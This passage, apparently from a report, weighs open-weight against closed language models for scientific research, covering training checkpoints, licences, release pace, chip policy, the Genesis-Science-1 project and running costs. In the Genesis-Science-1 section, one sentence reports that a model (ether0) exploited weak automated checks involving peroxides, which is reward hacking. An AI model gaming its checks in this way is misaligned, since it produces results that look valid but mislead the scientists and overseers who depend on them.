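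Misha Laskin, who runs the open-model company Reflection AI, takes the opposite view. "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model," he told Axios (*Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*). Proofs like this one are counterexamples, and so are molecules that scientists design with a closed model, then make and measure in a laboratory. His claim is more reasonable for research on how a model reached its answer.

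A closed model can also be enough for a one-time labelling job, even though nobody can check every label. Experts can label a random sample of the documents, as in the earlier example with 50,000 abstracts, and the group can then correct its results using the model's errors on that sample. This works even if the company changed the model halfway through the run, because the sample includes documents from both halves. The group must save all the labels, though, and may be unable to process next year's papers in the same way.

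Michaelov and colleagues say researchers should generally not choose a closed model over an open-weight one on reported performance alone. That seems right for a paper comparing models, but a biologist with a practical problem can reasonably try both on a few hundred items from the task and use whichever does better.

### Training data and checkpoints

Researchers can't tell from a model's weights alone what data it was trained on. To find out, they need a fully open model such as Ai2's Olmo. Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data and code, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

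*Olmo 3* (2025) shows how much the intermediate stages matter. The scores below are for the 7-billion-weight version. After the main pretraining, a short stage called "midtraining" uses selected data, much of it scientific and mathematical. A further stage trains the model to handle longer texts.

| After this stage | Tokens seen | Mathematics | Code | Science and technology, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
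| Main pretraining | 5.9 trillion | 23.5 | 19.8 | 64.0 |
| Midtraining | 6 trillion | 59.8 | 31.9 | 67.2 |
| Longer texts | 6.05 trillion | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.4 |

Midtraining accounts for less than 2% of the tokens, but it more than doubled the mathematics score. The score then fell by about five points in the next stage, probably through mild forgetting.

Meta published only the finished Llama base models, so the AstroSage team had to add its astronomy papers at the end and then repair some of the damage by merging. With Olmo, a group could add its papers before, during or after midtraining and compare the results. It could then fine-tune the adapted model on Ai2's own data. The AstroSage team couldn't do the same with Llama because Meta's fine-tuning data is private.

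Public training data also helps researchers check for contamination. AstroMLab-1 could only look for indirect signs that models had memorised the review articles behind its questions. Olmo's training data is public, so researchers can search it for those articles.

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists outside studies that depended on this kind of access. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate apparent progress, so searching for exact copies is not enough. Others searched the training text to study how models reason about drug names, or examined whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on.

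Ai2 is arguing for its own product here, and says that a fully open model was essential in every case. That is clearly true of the studies that searched the training data, but a study of bias in clinical applications, also on the list, could probably have been done in part with the weights alone.

This openness limits the choice of models. The Olmo models in *Answering in the User's Variety* have between 1 and 32 billion weights, while AstroSage's larger backbone has 70 billion. An ordinary open-weight model may be better for a group that mainly wants the best assistant. If a group wants to explain why its tool works, or how training on a field's literature changes a model, Olmo is worth considering first.

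### Licences

De Haan and colleagues released AstroSage-70B under the Llama 3.1 Community License, which also covers tools built on Llama, so Meta's conditions apply to it. They called the licence "highly permissive" when they published the smaller AstroSage model.

Llama's licence is fair for most astronomers, who can download, change and share the model for free. It requires people who publish an adapted model to put "Llama" in its name, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. It also prohibits some uses, including nuclear industries and applications, so a fusion laboratory should probably ask a lawyer before adapting the same model.

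Later models from the same developer may have different licence terms. According to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a 2026 overview by the analyst firm RedMonk, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence than K2. Alibaba released the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache, a standard open-source licence, but the largest version under one that restricts commercial use. A group that moves its tool to a newer model therefore has to read that model's licence.

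A standard licence for models would save much of this work. The Linux Foundation has written one, OpenMDW, which already covers 19 Nvidia models. In August the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve it. RedMonk was unsure that it would succeed. A more basic legal problem is that nobody knows whether copyright applies to weights. If it doesn't, licences that rely on copyright may not be enforceable.

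The papers used for training also raise copyright questions. Authors who post a paper on arXiv let the server distribute it, but they or their journals usually keep the other rights. Japan and the European Union have copyright exceptions that cover much text and data mining for research, but the law in some other countries is less clear. Publishing the cleaned text of 250,000 papers would be harder to justify than training on it, which is probably one reason scientific groups tend to release the model weights but not the training text.

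The AstroSage team calls its model open source, but it is only open-weight. When de Haan and colleagues published the 8-billion-weight version, they did not release the millions of question-and-answer pairs used to train it, because they were still using them to develop the next model. Another astronomy group that wanted to adapt Qwen or Olmo would have had to generate its own pairs.

Fine-tuning examples written by a closed model may carry restrictions too. RedMonk notes that many companies' terms restrict training other models on their models' output. GPT-4 wrote a third of AstroLLaMA-Chat's examples, and Gemini wrote the descriptions of stars for the spectrum model. A university's lawyers may want to check the terms before the group publishes, even though a tool that reads stellar spectra hardly competes with Google.

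### A supply of new backbones

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and AstroSage is still based on it. Retraining takes too much computing time for the team to do it for every new release, but they need a good open-weight model to be available when they next get the chance to retrain.

The strongest open-weight models are fairly close to the closed ones. By Raschka's measure, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026 and about three months behind on December 3, since the lag grows every day until the next release. The best American open-weight model is now Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind at its release. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, so American scientists who want to build on a domestic model were better off then.

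Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks whose data anyone can download and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open models train more on material resembling the public tests. Because research problems are new, they are more like the private tests, and the larger figure may be the better guide for scientists.

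Most groups also can't use the leading model as a backbone. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit version would just fit on one of Argonne's eight-processor Minerva nodes, with almost no room for the KV cache. Full training would need three times the memory of the 16-bit weights, or about 17 terabytes, which is more than all eight Minerva nodes have together. LoRA might be feasible on those nodes, but hardly any university could attempt it.

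Scientists therefore depend on developers continuing to publish good models with 8 billion to about 70 billion weights. RedMonk finds that American open-weight models, such as gpt-oss, Gemma and Granite, tend to be small enough for local use, while Chinese developers mostly build large ones. Important exceptions include the smaller Qwen models, which many scientific groups adapt. Meta described Muse Spark, its successor to Llama, as unsuitable for open release. It then promised the weights of a smaller version but had not released them when RedMonk wrote.

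Most of the best open-weight models come from China, so decisions by the Chinese and US governments can affect scientists elsewhere. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

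Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but that month it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4. According to the same report, the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and the chip rule could push the release of GLM-5.5 into 2027.

A slower pace of model releases would do limited harm to scientific tools, since a group that takes two years to replace its underlying model can skip several releases anyway. A ban would matter more, because it could stop a laboratory that depends on government money from using even the weights it has already downloaded. In July, the White House raised the idea of stopping American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models.

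In the long term, the biggest risk is that companies stop publishing weights because it isn't profitable. *Open Weight Durability*, an essay on a developer's personal site, argues that today's releases depend on temporary conditions, including heavy investment in AI and the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes openness attractive to developers trailing them. It predicts that a Chinese laboratory that overtook Claude and GPT would probably keep its best weights private. Meta's record fits this prediction. The essay also describes chipmakers as more dependable sources, because Nvidia sells more processors if there are good models to run on them.

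Lambert's newsletter post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) also treats the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability. Lambert expects businesses to use open models increasingly for repetitive tasks, which would bring more investment in efficient, domain-specific models. Scientists could benefit from these models built for business customers, since sorting abstracts and copying values into tables are repetitive tasks too.

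### Genesis-Science-1

A government can pay for a backbone model that has no obvious business case. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, announced such a model, Genesis-Science-1, as part of the Genesis Mission. The American company Arcee AI is building it. In August the Department of Energy (2026) publicised a wider Genesis Open Models Initiative and invited universities and companies to contribute. Genesis-Science-1 is the initiative's first model.

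The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes needs that closely match those of the groups in earlier sections. Its laboratories may need to run a model on their own machines, keep one version for years, adapt it to a specialised field and avoid permanent dependence on an outside API. The document adds that a laboratory using open weights must still provide permissions, testing and audit logs.

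Another reason, given in Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), is that institutions with sensitive work care who trained a model and under which country's laws. Arcee praises the Chinese laboratories' models but wants American science to have a domestic alternative. The company sells services around its own open models, so it has an interest in this argument.

The model will have around a trillion weights and build on Trinity, Arcee's existing model family, whose largest member has 400 billion. Arcee has secured the computing power and is responsible for training. Scientists at the laboratories choose the problems, supply data and judge the results.

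Much of the planned training takes place in what the department calls scientific workbenches. A workbench recreates a real piece of research, with its code, data, documentation, logs, partial results and failures. For example, the model might receive an old Fortran program, a simulation that stopped halfway and conflicting logs, and then have to decide which result to trust and what to run next. The first subjects are modernising supercomputer code, analysing experiments, running series of simulations, materials science and energy systems.

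This addresses a weakness that exam questions don't reveal. In the test on gas filaments described earlier, leading models used a wrong value from a note without mentioning that their own formula contradicted it. Practice on messy records could teach a model to notice such conflicts, but it could also teach the model to exploit weak checks, as ether0 did with peroxides. The department is asking scientists for scoring rules and automatic checks as well as data, and the quality of those checks will probably determine how useful the training is.

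The model will work through software that limits what it can do, runs approved tools in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and records the prompts, code changes, data and conclusions of each run. People have to approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and the model will not get unrestricted access to the department's systems. These controls are part of the surrounding software, so a university that downloads only the weights will have to build its own.

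The rules for contributors deal with some of the rights problems that projects like AstroSage face. Contributors keep ownership of their material and state how the project may use it, and reviewers check rights and handling before accepting it. The Department of Energy (2026) required contributors of data for the later stages of training to apply by August 25 and deliver by September 14, and it expects further rounds about every three months.

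Arcee promised to release the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations by the end of 2026. As of early December, neither Arcee nor the department seems to have announced a release. Finishing a trillion-weight model by the deadline from material delivered in mid-September would be fast, so a delay would not be surprising.

Even if the model arrives on time, it may not meet every need. The list of planned releases doesn't include the training data, so the model would be open-weight rather than fully open. At 16 bits, its weights would take up about 2 terabytes, so most university groups could use it only through a shared service like Argonne's. Smaller versions would probably be more useful to a chemistry department.

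Axios reported in May that a second supplier, Reflection AI, would provide models for the national laboratories to customise on the department's own computers. At the time, Reflection had not published a frontier open-weight model but planned to do so later in the year.

### Cost, energy and upkeep

Hosting companies make strong open models fairly cheap, which weakens one argument for running a model locally. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At that price, reading 3 billion tokens of astronomy papers would cost $6,000 before any output. De Haan and colleagues estimated about $1,000 for AstroSage-70B, and a model with 8 billion weights would cost even less. The savings matter most to groups that repeat such jobs often.

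Closed models can also be free. In November, OpenAI expanded its academic programme, which gives access to its frontier models, to 200,000 researchers worldwide. For someone with occasional questions, this is better than buying a graphics card. The programme is built around ChatGPT, so it probably won't help much with a job covering 300,000 papers, and OpenAI can end it at any time.

Electricity costs far less than the hardware and the people who look after it. In Argonne's heavy test, one server with eight processors produced 1,677 output tokens per second from a 70-billion-weight model, or a million tokens in about ten minutes. A server of that type draws at most about 6.5 kilowatts, so a million tokens use at most about 1.1 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 16 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

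Local models save energy mainly when they are small. The arithmetic needed per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights the model uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. AstroSage-8B uses about a thirteenth as many, so it should need much less energy per token. AstroSage-70B uses two thirds as many, and a commercial data centre running Kimi could easily make up that difference with newer chips and fuller batches. A university server also keeps drawing power when it sits idle overnight. Running a small model on a machine that is busy anyway saves energy, but buying a machine for the purpose may not.

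Someone also has to pay to keep all of this working. Investors and chipmakers fund the main inference engines, and the models have similar backers, according to RedMonk's overview. Nvidia and IBM release open models to sell hardware and services, Google can pay for them out of advertising, and China subsidises its developers through programmes such as an $8 billion national AI fund. None of these backers has much reason to maintain an astronomy assistant or an adapter for star spectra.

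Research grants usually pay for building such a tool and publishing the paper. After that, somebody has to move it to a new backbone, retest it after engine updates, fix security problems and add recent literature. Permanent institutions are best suited to this work. Argonne, for example, put AstroSage-70B in its catalogue, although hosting a model is much less work than retraining it.

Public money for models may also compete with money for the research they are supposed to help. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, the Department of Energy official who leads the Genesis Mission, disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.
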